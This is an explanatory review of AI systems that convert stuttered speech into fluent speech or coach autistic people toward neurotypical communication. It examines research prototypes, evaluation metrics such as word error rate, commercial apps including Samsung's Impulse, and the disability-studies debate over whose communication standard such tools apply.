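# AI That Corrects Stuttering or Trains Autistic People to Act Neurotypical: Evidence and Ethics

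## What does it mean to normalise disabled communication?

Normalising disabled communication means making it more like that of people without the disability, either by training the person or by altering what reaches the listener. AI systems do both. For stuttering, some software turns a stuttered recording into fluent speech, and some apps drill the speaker in talking smoothly. For autism, some glasses, robots and chatbots teach eye contact, how to read faces and the replies that non-autistic people expect. Developers and many users see this as help with a real difficulty, while critics, many of whom are autistic or stutter, see it as pressure to hide a difference that does not need fixing.

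### Stuttering

Stuttering, or stammering, usually begins between the ages of two and five. *Knowns and unknowns about the neurobiology of stuttering* (Neef and Chang, 2024) describes it as an intermittent loss of control. The speaker knows exactly what to say and can move the lips and tongue, but at certain moments the movements freeze or repeat. A listener may hear a repeated sound, a stretched sound, or a block, which is a tense silence before the word comes out. *Effects of stuttering and sound avoidance on reference production and memory* spells the first two as "muh-muh-muh-my" and "mmmmy". Some speakers also blink, grimace or jerk a limb while trying to get the word out.

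Neef and Chang estimate that up to 8% of preschool children begin to stutter and that about a fifth of those never stop. In *Stuttering*, Chang, Below and colleagues (2025) summarise a workshop held by the US National Institute on Deafness and Other Communication Disorders and give slightly lower figures of over 5% of preschoolers and about 1% of adults. *Differential involvement of feedback and feedforward control networks across disfluency types* puts the worldwide total at more than 50 million adults.

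The same person can stutter badly in one conversation and hardly at all in the next. *Unraveling the mystery of stuttering* (Jalil, Ajwad and Jalil, 2026) reports that stuttering reliably eases when people sing, talk to themselves or read aloud in chorus with someone else. In the choral-reading studies it reviews, stuttering fell by between 78% and 100%, depending on the person. It reliably gets worse in front of an audience, with an authority figure, or when people have to say their own name. Many adults report that they do not stutter at all in speech meant only for themselves, and Chang and colleagues take this as a sign that stuttering requires a listener, real or imagined. That may be too strong, since some participants in the studies that Jalil and colleagues cite still stuttered when alone, though less. Because stuttering varies this much, a single recording is poor evidence of how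 someone speaks, which is a problem for anyone building or testing a speech tool.

Much of stuttering is inaudible. It is usually pictured as an iceberg, an image that goes back to Joseph Sheehan's 1970 book *Stuttering: Research and Therapy*, with repetitions and blocks above the water and a larger mass of fear, shame, anticipation and avoidance below. Neef and Chang open with a customer in a bakery who wants a pain au chocolat, blocks while ordering, sees the clerk grow uncomfortable, and asks for something else because its name is easier to say. Avoiding words, sounds or situations to hide a stutter is called covert stuttering. The customer's change of order is an example, although it came only after the clerk had noticed that something was wrong. Chang and colleagues report that the frequency and length of audible stutters are only weakly related to how much stuttering harms a person's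 life.

The hidden part of stuttering also complicates the data that speech AI depends on. *Cripping AI* (Tang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that when people who stutter reviewed a widely cited English dataset of stuttered speech, they disagreed with the existing labels on more than a quarter of the clips. They paid attention to breathing, tone and speed, while other annotators mostly listened for obvious acoustic events. This shows that there is less agreement about what counts as a stutter, and so about what AI should detect or remove, than a list of repetitions and blocks suggests. It does not show who was right, and professionals also disagree with one another about these labels.

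### Autistic communication

Autism is a neurodevelopmental condition too, and its diagnosis is based partly on differences in social communication, which vary widely. *Communication in Autistic Adults* (de Marchena, Cuneo and colleagues, 2025) discusses studies that followed people from childhood diagnosis into adulthood. Between 35% and 46% of them took the version of the standard assessment meant for people who do not speak in phrases. Many of these adults most need a way to express themselves at all, such as a picture board or a device that speaks for them. Most research leaves them out and describes autistic people who talk fluently.

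Fluent autistic speakers commonly prefer to say things outright and take words at face value. One autistic adult quoted by de Marchena and colleagues had memorised so many idioms and metaphors that translating them had become instant. The difficulty is mostly in understanding what people leave unsaid.

Wilson and Bishop (2022), in *Stage 2 registered report*, tested how well 102 autistic and 109 non-autistic adults understood implied answers. Participants watched short videos in which one character asks a yes-or-no question and the other answers indirectly. In one, a man who is asked "Did you hear what the police said?" replies "There were lots of trains going past." Participants then had to say whether he heard, and the expected answer was no. The autistic group got an average of 35.75 out of 40 items right, and the non-autistic group got 37.27. The groups did not differ on a grammar test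 in the same format. The difference is therefore real and specific to implied meaning, but for the typical participant it amounts to one or two more wrong answers out of 40.

In an earlier version of the test, which offered a "don't know" button, autistic adults were about six times as likely as non-autistic adults to press it instead of choosing the right answer. Without the button, they mostly answered those same items correctly. Wilson and Bishop therefore expected the new study to show a larger gap in confidence than in accuracy, but the two gaps were similar and modest. Their autistic volunteers were also unusually well educated, with nearly three-quarters holding a degree or studying for one, so the result may not hold for autistic people with learning disabilities. Several studies discussed in *Language in autism* suggest that autistic people often understand conventional indirect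 requests such as "Can you pass me the salt?"

Autistic adults may also gesture or time their "ums" differently, and some told researchers that people think they are lying because their facial expressions don't match their words. Recent studies of verbally fluent adults find little or no overall difference in how accurately autistic and non-autistic people recognise emotions in faces, which matters for any tool meant to teach that skill. Even so, one participant quoted in the same review found reading body language possible but far more tiring.

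### Deficit, barrier, difference

People disagree about what kind of problem a stuttering block or an averted gaze is, and disability studies has names for the main positions. Under the medical model, disability is a deficit in the person, and the aim is to treat it. The Stuttering Severity Instrument, a standard clinical test, fits this view because a therapist marks each stutter in a speech sample, and fewer and shorter stutters mean a better score.

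On the social model, disability is a mismatch between a person and surroundings built for someone else. Tang and colleagues give the example of Martha's Vineyard, an island off Massachusetts where hearing and deaf people alike once used sign language, so the person who seemed disabled was the one who could not sign. Something similar happens on a smaller scale with stuttering. In *Communicative practices and perceptions towards stuttering people in South Africa*, interviewees who stutter were often anxious around strangers and tried to stay with people who already knew about their speech. Being with these people was part of what helped, but they also worked on the speech itself by taking a deep breath first, slowing down and choosing their words with care.

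Neither model covers everything. A kinder clerk would have made the bakery less humiliating and might have made the block less likely, but the clerk did not create the feeling of a jaw that will not move. Chang and colleagues accept that stuttered speech need not count as disordered in itself, but still hold that therapy matters for those who want it.

Neurodiversity is the view that autism and similar conditions are natural variations in human minds, not in themselves disorders to be removed. For example, diagnostic manuals list repetitive behaviour as a symptom of autism, but supporters of neurodiversity point out that it often communicates something and ask what therapists gain by suppressing it. This view is compatible with treating the epilepsy or poor sleep that often accompany autism.

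Ableism means treating non-disabled ways of moving, speaking or thinking as the standard by which people are valued. *Anti-ableism and scientific accuracy in autism research* (Bottema-Beutel, Kapp and colleagues, 2023) gives the history of echolalia, an autistic child's repetition of other people's words. The psychiatrist Leo Kanner, who wrote the first case reports on autism, dismissed it as "semantically and conversationally valueless", and therapists then designed treatments to reduce it. Kanner and the therapists had assumed, without checking, that unusual speech had no meaning. Researchers who later studied real conversations found that children changed the intonation of a borrowed phrase, or added and dropped words, to redirect a conversation or signal agreement.

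Other autism researchers object that the campaign against ableist language goes too far. They argue that some autistic people have intellectual disabilities, speak little and need constant support, and that nobody can study or help them without words such as "severe" or "profound". Bottema-Beutel and colleagues reply that no description is free of values. That is a fair point, but it does not settle which words serve the people with the greatest needs, and echolalia is an example chosen because the deficit view of it turned out to be wrong.

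Masking, or camouflaging, means hiding autistic traits or imitating non-autistic behaviour to be accepted. An employee is masking when she forces herself to hold her manager's gaze while rehearsing small talk she prepared on the train. Masking is the nearest autistic counterpart to covert stuttering. *Applications of identity-based theories to understand the impact of stigma and camouflaging* is one of several works that connect masking with stigma and poor mental health.

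In 2012 the autistic sociologist Damian Milton proposed the "double empathy problem", the idea that when autistic and non-autistic people fail to understand each other, the failure is mutual. *Mutual (Mis)understanding* quotes his description of it as "a disjuncture in reciprocity between two differently disposed social actors". De Marchena and colleagues give the example of asking questions to check one's understanding, which is often polite among autistic people but which non-autistic people often hear as rude or as a challenge to authority. A coach who trains an autistic person to stop asking these questions treats the non-autistic interpretation as the correct one. *Do you feel me?* notes that the thesis was initially based on limited evidence, mainly Milton's own experience, anecdotes and a little interview data. Experiments have since given it some support.

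### Why stuttering and autism tools belong in one discussion

One practice that Tang and colleagues criticise in AI research on disability is using medical categories to build systems that fit disabled people to non-disabled standards. Their two examples are correcting dysfluent speech and training autistic people in neurotypical social behaviour. Their paper, for a 2026 conference on fairness in computing, covers AI research on disability in general and draws on crip theory, a branch of disability scholarship named after a reclaimed slur.

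The argument is roughly that designers have to decide what counts as good output, and they usually take that standard from non-disabled people, often without noticing that they have made a choice. A diagnostic label then turns any difference from the standard into a fault. A tool designed to remove the difference is based on that judgement, however well it works. The same habit shapes the training data. Tang and colleagues, for instance, object to datasets that assume each face shows one specific emotion, because people's readings of the same face vary with the person and the setting. They would rather see tools that support neurodivergent expression, help neurotypical colleagues understand autistic ones, or let people who stutter choose captions that keep their stutters.

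The paper says that such systems may reinforce flawed medical models unless people examine them critically and design them carefully, which leaves open the possibility of a speech corrector or social coach that does no such harm. It offers its framework as a starting point, not a fixed method. It acknowledges that writing about whole groups risks abstracting away from disabled people's experiences, that not all disabled people want to be called "crip", and that claiming the identity can itself reflect privilege. It adds that ableism remains a daily reality. The paper only partly answers whether an AI system should advise autistic workers on adapting to neurotypical expectations. It says a crip approach would change the workplace, but this doesn't help a worker decide what to do before the workplace changes.

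The paper has gaps beyond those its authors list. Three of the four authors work with AImpower.org, a nonprofit for people who stutter, and one of them has lived experience of stuttering. Their stuttering case study draws on years of work with that community, but the paper has no separate case study of autism. They cite correction and training tools without testing any, so their evidence concerns the assumptions behind the tools and provides little information about the effects on users.

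Stuttering correction and eye-contact training also differ in how they relate to a person's intentions. Someone in the middle of a stuttering block is trying to speak and can't get the word out, so fluent output may be closer to what they intended than the sound they made. An autistic person who looks away while thinking is usually not failing at anything they set out to do. The objection to overriding someone's way of communicating is therefore stronger for eye-contact training than for speech correction. However, some people who stutter value their stutter and do not want it edited out, and some autistic people very much want to get better at reading social situations. The comparison is still useful because it raises the question of whose standard a tool applies.

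### Understood, accepted, or passing

Arguments about these tools often confuse three aims. Being understood means that the listener knows what the speaker means. Being accepted means that people notice the stutter or autistic manner and still treat the speaker as a full participant. Passing means that nobody notices either trait.

A bakery customer who stutters might avoid blocking on "pain au chocolat" by ordering something else. The clerk would notice nothing, but the customer would go home without the pastry they wanted. An autistic person who asks many clarifying questions may understand perfectly but lose other people's goodwill. *School‐Age Differences in Reasonable Accommodations for Students Who Stutter* describes students who "pass as fluent" as looking like mild cases, though they can be struggling badly. Passing may therefore deprive them of the support that acceptance would bring.

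Fluency and communication skill are also separable. *CARE Model of Treatment for stuttering* describes two experiments in which untrained observers (238 and 158 people) rated a skilled communicator who stuttered at a rate of 15% clearly above a fluent presenter who communicated poorly. Rating a presenter is different from deciding whom to hire, and the result comes from work supporting a therapy based on the distinction between fluency and communication skill. Still, it is evidence against the idea that fluency has to come first.

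Specialists disagree about which aim should come first. At the workshop that Chang and colleagues summarise, some participants wanted new treatments that make speech more fluent, because many people who stutter ask for them. Many others thought the main goal should be effective communication, whether or not the person stutters, and some wanted more effort to change public attitudes. Most agreed that goals should depend on the individual, and that therapy should above all reduce the harm stuttering does to people's lives.

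How to measure a tool's success depends on its aim. Speech recognition that can handle a stutter helps the speaker be understood without changing their voice. Software that replaces the stutter with fluent audio may also help the speaker be understood, but it lets them pass as fluent too, and a test of how many words the listener catches cannot separate these two effects. Counting a child's eye contacts before and after training measures how closely the child matches a neurotypical pattern. A different study would be needed to find out whether the child has made a friend or follows conversations with less effort.

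## How does AI turn stuttered speech into fluent speech?

Software can take a stutter out of speech in three ways. It can cut the stuttered stretches from a recording and join up the rest. It can transcribe the speech, tidy the text and have a synthetic voice read it out. It can also use a neural network to convert stuttered audio directly into fluent audio. Cutting keeps the speaker's own voice, while the other two methods replace it with a generated one. They can produce smoother speech, but they can also change what the speaker said in more ways.

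### Cutting out the stutter

The simplest way to find a stutter is to look for sound that barely changes. *StutterZero and StutterFormer* (Xu, 2025) describes a method by Arjun and colleagues that does this. A program slices the recording into windows of 20 to 50 milliseconds and reduces each to a short list of numbers describing its sound. It then calculates the correlation between neighbouring windows, where 1 means the two lists rise and fall in the same pattern. Fluent speech changes quickly because the tongue and lips keep moving, but the windows inside a stretched "mmmmy" are nearly identical. When the correlation reaches 0.92, a threshold the developers found by trial, the program deletes the redundant windows.

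The method removed 67 of 70 prolongations and 54 of 60 repetitions from a small set of recordings. Arjun and colleagues did not test it on blocks or on interjections such as "um". Their score counts only the stutters removed, so it does not measure how much fluent speech was also removed. The method could remove fluent speech by mistake, because dragging out "sooo" for emphasis or saying "very, very" produces much the same acoustic pattern as a stutter.

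Harvill, Hasegawa-Johnson and Yoo (2022), in *Frame-Level Stutter Detection*, replaced the fixed threshold with a neural network that estimates the probability that the speaker is stuttering in each hundredth of a second. Training such a network would normally require people to mark where each stutter starts and stops, which is slow. Harvill and colleagues instead added artificial stutters to 360 hours of fluent recordings, so they knew exactly where each one was. They repeated random sounds or words two to five times, or stretched sounds to between two and four times their length. They then trained the network further on real podcast clips, whose labels showed only whether a clip contained a certain kind of stutter. To clean a recording, the program finds each moment where the probability passes a set level and cuts outwards in both directions until the probability falls below 0.1.

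Human raters then listened to 20 clips for each of three kinds of stutter. They heard less stuttering in every processed version, but most versions matched the intended words slightly less well because the program had also cut some fluent speech. The program did best on prolongations, where one version removed almost all the stuttering with no significant loss of words.

Harvill and colleagues left out blocks, which are harder to remove because they are often silent. A program that shortened every long silence would also erase pauses for thought.

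*FluentSpeech* (2023) replaces only the stuttered parts of a recording and leaves the fluent parts as the speaker said them. One component locates the stuttered parts, and another generates new audio for them, using the surrounding speech as context.

### What counts as an error?

The remaining methods have to get the speaker's words right, and researchers usually score them by word error rate. This is the number of words that a system substitutes, deletes or inserts, divided by the number of words in a reference transcript:

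Word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) ÷ words in the reference

Suppose someone says "I w- w- want want to order a pizza", and a speech recogniser outputs "I want to order a pizza". The error rate is 0% when measured against an intended transcript, which records what the speaker meant to say, because all six words match. It is 33% when measured against a verbatim transcript, which records every sound and repetition, because the recogniser dropped two instances of "w-" and one of "want" from the nine items.

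Now suppose another recogniser writes out all nine items. Its error rate is 0% against the verbatim transcript but 50% against the intended one, because it has inserted three extra words into a six-word sentence. Each recogniser scores perfectly against one transcript and poorly against the other because the choice of reference determines whether the stutter counts as content or as noise.

A silent block, such as getting stuck for three seconds before "order", would not change either reference transcript or any score unless the transcriber added a special mark.

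The choice of reference transcript also changes which system scores best. *What Counts as an Error?* (Toyin, Umesh and Aldarmaki, 2026) tested 11 speech recognisers on 3,430 segments from FluencyBank, an archive of recordings of people who stutter, and scored them against both verbatim and intended-speech transcripts. NVIDIA's Canary model had the lowest error rate on intended speech, at 13.85%. Another NVIDIA model had the lowest on verbatim speech, at 17.2%, but ranked fifth on intended speech, at 27.43%.

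The gap probably comes from how the two models work. Canary predicts each word partly from the words it has already produced, which pushes its output towards an ordinary sentence. The other model relies mostly on the sound at each moment, so it keeps more of the repeated fragments. Different training data probably does not explain the gap, because NVIDIA trained its models mostly on the same collection of speech.

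In *J-j-j-just Stutter* (2025), Sridhar and Wu, who both stutter, found a similar shift between two versions of Whisper, OpenAI's widely used speech recogniser. When a speaker repeated the first sound of "just", Whisper's large-v2 model wrote "So, j-j-j-j-j-just", and the newer large-v3 wrote "so just". Large-v3 was also worse at keeping repeated words. Sridhar and Wu call this a regression because it takes away people's ability to have their speech represented as they produced it, though engineers who score models against transcripts of what speakers intended to say would call it progress.

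Toyin and colleagues argue that researchers who choose a verbatim or intended reference transcript without saying which are also judging how a person's speech should be represented. They reviewed papers from the main speech conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found that only Sridhar and Wu had scored systems against both. A writer dictating an article probably wants the intended version, while a therapist assessing a stutter needs the verbatim one. People who stutter differ about which they prefer.

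One model can produce both verbatim and intended transcripts, so developers do not have to choose a single style for everyone. In *Transcription Policy as a Latent Variable*, Wagner, Zusag and Thallinger (2026) trained a version of Whisper on pairs of verbatim and intended transcripts of the same audio, each tagged by style, so that changing the tag switches the style of the output. They also tested how the choice of style affects measured accuracy on speech in general. On a collection of TED talks, ordinary Whisper's error rate was 5.7% or 7.3% depending only on which reference transcript it was scored against, although it missed the same share of content words each time.

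Even with the right reference transcript, word error rate treats all mistakes alike. In an example from Toyin and colleagues, a speaker said "twenty percent environmental" and Whisper transcribed it as "20 percent environmental". This counts as an error in one of three words, though no reader would misunderstand it. Replacing "twenty" with "ninety" would get the same score.

### Transcribe, repair, speak

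*STEAMROLLER* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that converts stuttered speech to text, corrects the text and reads it aloud. First, Whisper transcribes the speech. It often turns repeated syllables into real words, so a stutter on "different" can come out as several unrelated words. Three "repair agents", which are copies of the large language model GPT-4o with instructions for handling five kinds of stutter, then each propose a corrected transcript. A "master agent" compares the proposals and either accepts one or sends them back with comments, for up to three rounds. Finally, a voice-cloning model reads the accepted text in an imitation of the speaker's voice, without needing any earlier samples of it. In one example from the paper, "I never lost a pa- pa- passenger" becomes "I never lost a passenger".

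This works when the original words can still be worked out from the recogniser's mistakes, but sometimes they can't. Sridhar and Wu ran Whisper on about 2,600 three-second podcast clips and checked by hand for invented words. The large-v2 model invented text in 14% of the stuttered clips and 3.3% of the fluent ones. With large-v3, the rates fell to 2.9% and 0.9%. Rates were highest for repeated sounds, at 22.6% with large-v2 and 6.9% with large-v3. When one speaker stretched a sound in "that I like one", large-v2 wrote "that I like won those fights". In another clip, large-v3 turned a stutter on "earth" into a string of "oink"s.

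A language model that receives only "that I like won those fights" can make it grammatical, but nothing in the text shows that the recogniser added the fights. The listener would then hear a copy of the speaker's voice fluently saying something the speaker never said. The rates may not apply to STEAMROLLER, because the clips were very short, which gives a recogniser little context, and STEAMROLLER uses a smaller version of Whisper than either of these.

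Extra words are the most common error when AI transcribes stuttered speech. *From User Perceptions to Technical Improvement* (2023) found that insertions made up 80.9% of a recogniser's errors on stuttered speech, while deletions made up only 1.6%. This helps text repair, because a surplus word is easier to remove than a missing one is to guess. Developers can also train the recogniser on stuttered speech. Mujtaba and Mahapatra, cited by Xu, cut the error rate of a small Whisper model from 33.88% to 9.39% this way.

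STEAMROLLER tests its system on the English part of FluencyBank, excluding 128 of the 245 recordings because they were conversations between children and adults with short or broken utterances. It uses three speech recognisers for the first step. With Whisper, the text repair lowered the error rate from 21.5% to 15.4%. The average across the three fell from about 28% to 18%, a drop of 10.46 percentage points (reported as 10.46%). Running the final synthetic speech back through the recognisers gave an average error rate of 19.7%, or about one error for every five words, although some of those errors come from the recognisers and not the speech.

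They also ran a study in which 23 people who stutter each read a 150-word passage aloud and then compared the original with the repaired version. Error rates fell from 33.5% to 22.6% for the four participants with severe stutters, and from 14.2% to 11.0% for the seven with mild ones. Participants rated their satisfaction with the repaired text 4.30 out of 5 on average.

The same people then talked with a researcher online for seven to ten minutes while the system repaired their speech. They rated the repaired audio 4.52 out of 5 for naturalness but only 3.4 for how much it sounded like them. Seven said the voice lacked warmth and did not fully resemble the speaker. One said the system "helps me express myself more fluently and be better understood". All these ratings come from people who stutter, so they do not show whether other listeners found the repaired speech easier to follow or the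 cloned voice odd.

STEAMROLLER took an average of 3.77 seconds to process a segment of 50 to 100 words. Most participants found this delay acceptable for longer stretches of speech, but two said it could disrupt spontaneous conversation. The wait may be longer for a listener who hears only the repaired voice, because output comes only after a segment ends, and 50 words take about 20 seconds to say at an ordinary pace.

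The developers acknowledge that removing repetitions and fillers can alter tone and rhythm, which sometimes carry meaning. They consider this acceptable for the sake of clarity because listeners usually cannot tell a deliberate repetition from a stutter. That is a weak defence for a system meant to speak for someone, because the speaker does know the difference and has no chance to object before the listener hears the result.

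### From audio to audio

The third method skips the separate transcript and has a precedent in other kinds of atypical speech. In *Parrotron*, Biadsy, Weiss and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network at Google to convert anyone's speech into the voice of one standard speaker with a fixed accent. They then adapted it for a deaf speaker, whose speech became easier to understand. Xu, who stutters, developed StutterZero and StutterFormer in a project at a high school in New Jersey and presents them as the first models to use this method for stuttering.

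StutterZero and StutterFormer both start from a spectrogram, a picture of how much energy the sound has at each pitch over time. An encoder compresses the stuttered spectrogram into a list of numbers that represent its content. One decoder uses these numbers to build a fluent spectrogram piece by piece, which an algorithm converts into sound. Another decoder predicts the letters of the sentence. Training adjusts the model to reduce the total error of the two decoders. StutterZero uses an older type of network that processes sound in sequence, while StutterFormer uses the transformer design also used in large language models.

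When Xu removed the letter decoder and retrained the models, StutterZero's word error rate rose from 11.6% to 33.9% and StutterFormer's from 8% to 22.1%. So the models produce speech without a transcript, but they learn to produce it largely from text.

To train a model like this, developers need pairs of recordings in which the same sentence is spoken once with a stutter and once without. Almost no such pairs exist, so Xu created them. The stuttered recordings were about 14 hours of podcast clips of real stuttering from the SEP-28K dataset and 20 hours of LibriStutter, in which researchers had cut and duplicated parts of fluent recordings to imitate stuttering. LibriStutter comes with transcripts but the podcast clips do not, so Xu trained a small Whisper model on LibriStutter and used it to write fluent transcripts for the podcasts. A text-to-speech program called MeloTTS then read all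 the transcripts aloud, and the models learned to produce these fluent readings.

The models therefore learned how MeloTTS would read each sentence, not how the person in the recording would sound when speaking fluently. Training penalises any difference from the synthetic version, including its pace, intonation and voice. If the speaker paused before a punchline or stressed a word, nothing in the training encourages the model to keep the pause or the stress. Xu acknowledges this mismatch and suggests adding an encoder to capture the speaker's pitch and rhythm.

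Xu summarizes the results as a 24% reduction in word error rate for StutterZero and 28% for StutterFormer, compared with a medium-sized Whisper model. These are percentage-point reductions, from 36.1% for Whisper to 11.6% for StutterZero and 8% for StutterFormer. The relative reductions are about 68% and 78%.

The comparison favours the new models, however. Xu tested them on a random tenth of the data that also supplied the training clips, whereas Whisper had no special training on that data. The reference transcripts were fluent, so each repeated word that Whisper transcribed correctly counted as an error. For the podcast clips, a speech recogniser produced the references. Xu also built a transcribe-and-speak pipeline similar to STEAMROLLER but without the language models. Its error rate was 4%, lower than either direct model's, but it probably had an advantage because it had produced many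 of the references.

Xu also tested both models on 800 clips from FluencyBank, which was not used in training. StutterZero's error rate was 16.1% and StutterFormer's was 12.0%. This is the more demanding test, but Xu gives no Whisper result for it. Toyin and colleagues' results give a rough idea of how Whisper might perform. On their FluencyBank recordings, without any training on stuttering, Canary had an error rate of 13.85% and the largest Whisper model 16.13%, measured against transcripts of the intended speech. The clips and methods differ, so the results can't be used to rank the systems, but they suggest that the advantage over a good modern recogniser is far smaller than 28 points.

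No person judged the output of either model. Xu used an unmodified copy of Whisper as a stand-in for an average listener and had it transcribe the converted speech. That is a fair test of whether the words are preserved, but it doesn't measure whether the voice still sounds like the speaker's.

### What people can buy

Commercial tools in late 2026 do less than these prototypes attempt. Some edit recordings. According to Cleanvoice's *Say Goodbye to Stuttering*, users of this podcast editor upload their audio and download a file without the stutters. Cleanvoice's *How to remove mouth sounds and stutter?* explains that users can choose whether to remove stutters, clicks, lip smacks, or all of these. The App Store's *Voice Crush* listing advertises an "anti-stuttering app" that removes stutters from voice notes before the user sends them. Speakers can listen to the edited recording before sharing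 it, but editing doesn't help in a live conversation.

For live calls, the main approach is to convert whispers into a normal-sounding voice, because many people stutter less when they whisper. *Giving More People a Voice* (2024), from the mobile operators' trade body GSMA, gives a best-case reduction of 85%. Whispp, a Dutch company, makes an app that converts whispers during phone calls, using either a preset voice or a copy of the user's own voice made from recordings. Altered's *Restore Your Voice* offers a similar conversion for voice and video calls and mentions whispering as a way to reduce stuttering.

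These apps do not correct stuttering. Whispp states on the website of the Job Accommodation Network, a US advice service on workplace adjustments, that its technology will not improve disfluencies and that the whispering itself makes speech more relaxed and fluent. Someone who blocks while whispering still goes silent on the call. In a 2021 interview with Universiteit Leiden, Whispp's founder, Castermans, described the goal as helping people with a severe stutter express themselves as they want to, not as making them fluent.

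*Whispp*'s App Store listing advertises "delay-free" calls. That is more plausible for whispers than for stutters, because software can convert a whispered sound without knowing what comes next. To remove a repetition, it has to wait, because after the first "want" in "want want to order", nothing in the sound shows whether the speaker will repeat the word or move on.

Waiting for the speaker to finish creates a different problem. *Streaming Parrotron for on-device speech-to-speech conversion* (2022) describes a phone version of Google's converter that processes speech as it arrives but starts its output only when the speaker stops. Someone who stutters may fall silent in the middle of a sentence because of a block. In a test that Xu cites, Apple's speech recogniser cut off 23.8% of utterances from people who stutter before they had finished. A converter that mistook a block for the end of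 a sentence would start talking while the person was still trying to get the word out.

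## Does practising fluency with an app help people who stutter?

Practice apps try to change how a person speaks, unlike software that converts stuttered audio, which changes only what the listener hears. They do this mostly by teaching techniques that speech therapists have used for decades. The techniques reduce audible stuttering in many adults, at least for some months. It is less clear whether an app can teach them, or whether the smoother speech is worth the effort. An app launched in 2024 started a public argument about both questions.

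### Samsung's Impulse

In April 2024 Samsung and the advertising agency Cheil released Impulse, a free app for Galaxy Watches and Android devices. The watch taps out a rhythm on the wearer's wrist, and the wearer speaks in time with it. The One Show, an advertising competition that gave the app a merit award in 2025, lists four functions. One is a metronome for everyday speech. Two are exercises, one for rhythm and one for tone, with more than 250 levels each. Users repeat a recording in time with the vibrations, and software evaluates their voice. The fourth lets users upload or write a speech and rehearse it with an AI coach.

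Samsung and Cheil say that an algorithm translates words into vibrations. This is easy in an exercise or a prepared speech, where the app already has the text. In conversation the app doesn't have the words in advance, so it probably supplies little more than a steady beat, like a therapist's metronome.

The advertising promised much more. Cannes Lions' *Samsung Impulse* (2024), the agency's bronze-winning award entry, says the app replaces an internal metronome that synchronises brain and mouth, a "crucial and missing faculty" in everyone with a speech disorder. It calls rhythm therapy the only proven treatment. It also offers the app to people with Alzheimer's disease, stroke, dementia and ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. These conditions disrupt speech in different ways, and a rhythm felt on the wrist cannot restore lost words or wasted muscles.

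The evidence behind these claims was thin. Goldrich's *Top Spot of the Week* reports that 200 patients in several countries tested the app and that speech therapists' associations in Spain and Portugal endorsed it. Testers rated it 4.5 out of 5. In Muse by Clios' *Samsung Galaxy Watch App Uses AI to Fight Speech Disorders*, Cheil's Alejandro Di Trolio says the team analysed the participants' improvements, but the publicity gives no figures for them. The high rating shows that testers liked the app, but not whether they stuttered less or whether an ordinary metronome would have done as well.

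Forty organisations, including the Canadian group SPACE (Stuttering, People, Arts, Community, Education), signed The Petition Site's *Hold Samsung Accountable*, a petition against Impulse. They argue that therapists have used rhythmic methods for over a century, that the effects are short-lived, and that people who stutter often find speaking this way effortful, distracting and unpleasant. They object to a video that suggests the app can eliminate stuttering and says people "suffer" from it. LBB's launch announcement, *Ground-breaking AI app for Galaxy Watch Helps People with Speech Impediments* (2024), also refers to a "missing metronome" inside "sufferers". The signatories asked Samsung to consult stuttering organisations, stop marketing the app without research on quality of life, drop the stigmatising language, work with technology groups that already know the community, and build something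 new.

Most of this criticism is sound, but the petition is wrong to say that the app is available only for purchase. Samsung and Cheil released it free, although the watch is not free. Also, two of the three technology groups the petition names for Samsung to work with, AImpower.org and withVR, are signatories with an interest in being chosen.

Samsung and Cheil changed little about how they presented the app. The 2025 entry for the One Show no longer mentions a missing faculty or the only proven therapy, though nothing connects the new wording to the petition. It still presents the 4.5 rating as proof that the treatment is useful. *Impulse*, Cheil's page about the project, calls the treatment "discreet and stigma-free". A hidden device avoids stigma only as long as nobody hears the user stutter, so this amounts to a promise that users will pass as fluent.

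### Why a beat, a slower voice or an echo can help

A beat marks when to start the next syllable. One common explanation is that the brain of someone who stutters has trouble generating that timing signal, and an outside beat partly replaces it. The "missing metronome" idea is therefore partly right, but people who stutter say most of their words fluently and can usually sing without stuttering, so whatever is unreliable is not missing altogether. Speaking to a beat also makes speech slower and more even, which may itself help.

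Fluency shaping teaches people to start the voice gently, touch the lips and tongue together lightly, and keep the voice running from one word into the next. In the bakery, the customer would let the lips barely meet on the "p" of "pain au chocolat" and slide into the vowel, so that the closure is less tense and harder to get stuck on. In speech restructuring, the most researched form, people first practise speaking this way very slowly, then speed up until they sound as natural as they can. According to *The Use of an Interactive Social Simulation Tool for Adults Who Stutter*, this gives people a way to control a stutter but does not cure it. Using the technique in daily life is hard, and many adults return for maintenance groups or repeat the course.

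Stuttering modification, an older alternative, teaches people to stutter more easily rather than try to prevent stuttering. A speaker may ease out of a block halfway through the word, or pause after the word and say it again with less force.

Delayed auditory feedback plays speakers' own voices back to them a fraction of a second late, often through a device worn in the ear. The delay may help by slowing their speech, which gives them more time to plan the next sounds. At short delays, the echo may instead act like a second person speaking in unison, as in choral reading, where stuttering nearly disappears.

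Iimura, Yamamoto and Ishida (2026), in *Immediate Effects of Delayed Auditory Feedback on Stuttering*, searched for studies since 2000 that had tested delayed feedback without the pitch changes that many devices add. They found eight, with 98 participants, and could combine the results of five. Disfluency was 1.46 points lower on average with the delay, but the plausible range was from 4.83 points lower to 1.91 points higher, so the average benefit could be zero.

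The results were mixed. In one study, the delay reduced stuttering only in children and teenagers who stuttered severely. In two others, where most participants stuttered mildly or moderately, speech got worse. In another, nine Dutch speakers were given a device for three months. It helped in all five speaking tasks at the start, but only in reading aloud by the end. The effect may have worn off, or the participants' unaided speech may have improved. With so few participants, these results only hint at who might benefit, and they don't justify a company selling such a device to everyone who stutters.

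### What the treatment studies found in adults

Treatment aimed at fluency has the strongest evidence of any approach to stuttering, even according to *CARE Model of Treatment for stuttering*, which proposes an alternative. *Observer-rated outcomes of communication-centered treatment for adults who stutter* summarises the research, including several studies that found people were still more fluent three to twelve months after treatment. But the few randomised trials in adults show an inconsistent effect on the psychological consequences of stuttering, and one study found a 71% relapse rate. Listeners often rated speech produced with fluency techniques as no better than stuttered speech, or worse.

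Given this last finding, someone may work with an app for months to replace a stutter with slow, stretched speech and then find that listeners prefer the stutter. Judged by the number of stuttered syllables, the training would still count as a success.

Some newer results look better, but the studies are weaker. *Extended Clinical Follow-Up and Long-Term Stuttering Outcomes* (Almudhi, 2026) followed adults in Saudi Arabia who had completed a course that mixed fluency techniques with stuttering modification. They came back every month for two years and rated their satisfaction with their speech from 1 to 5. The average was 1.21 before treatment, 4.42 straight after it and 4.11 two years later. Only one participant met the study's definition of relapse, which was a drop of at least two points that lasted until the end.

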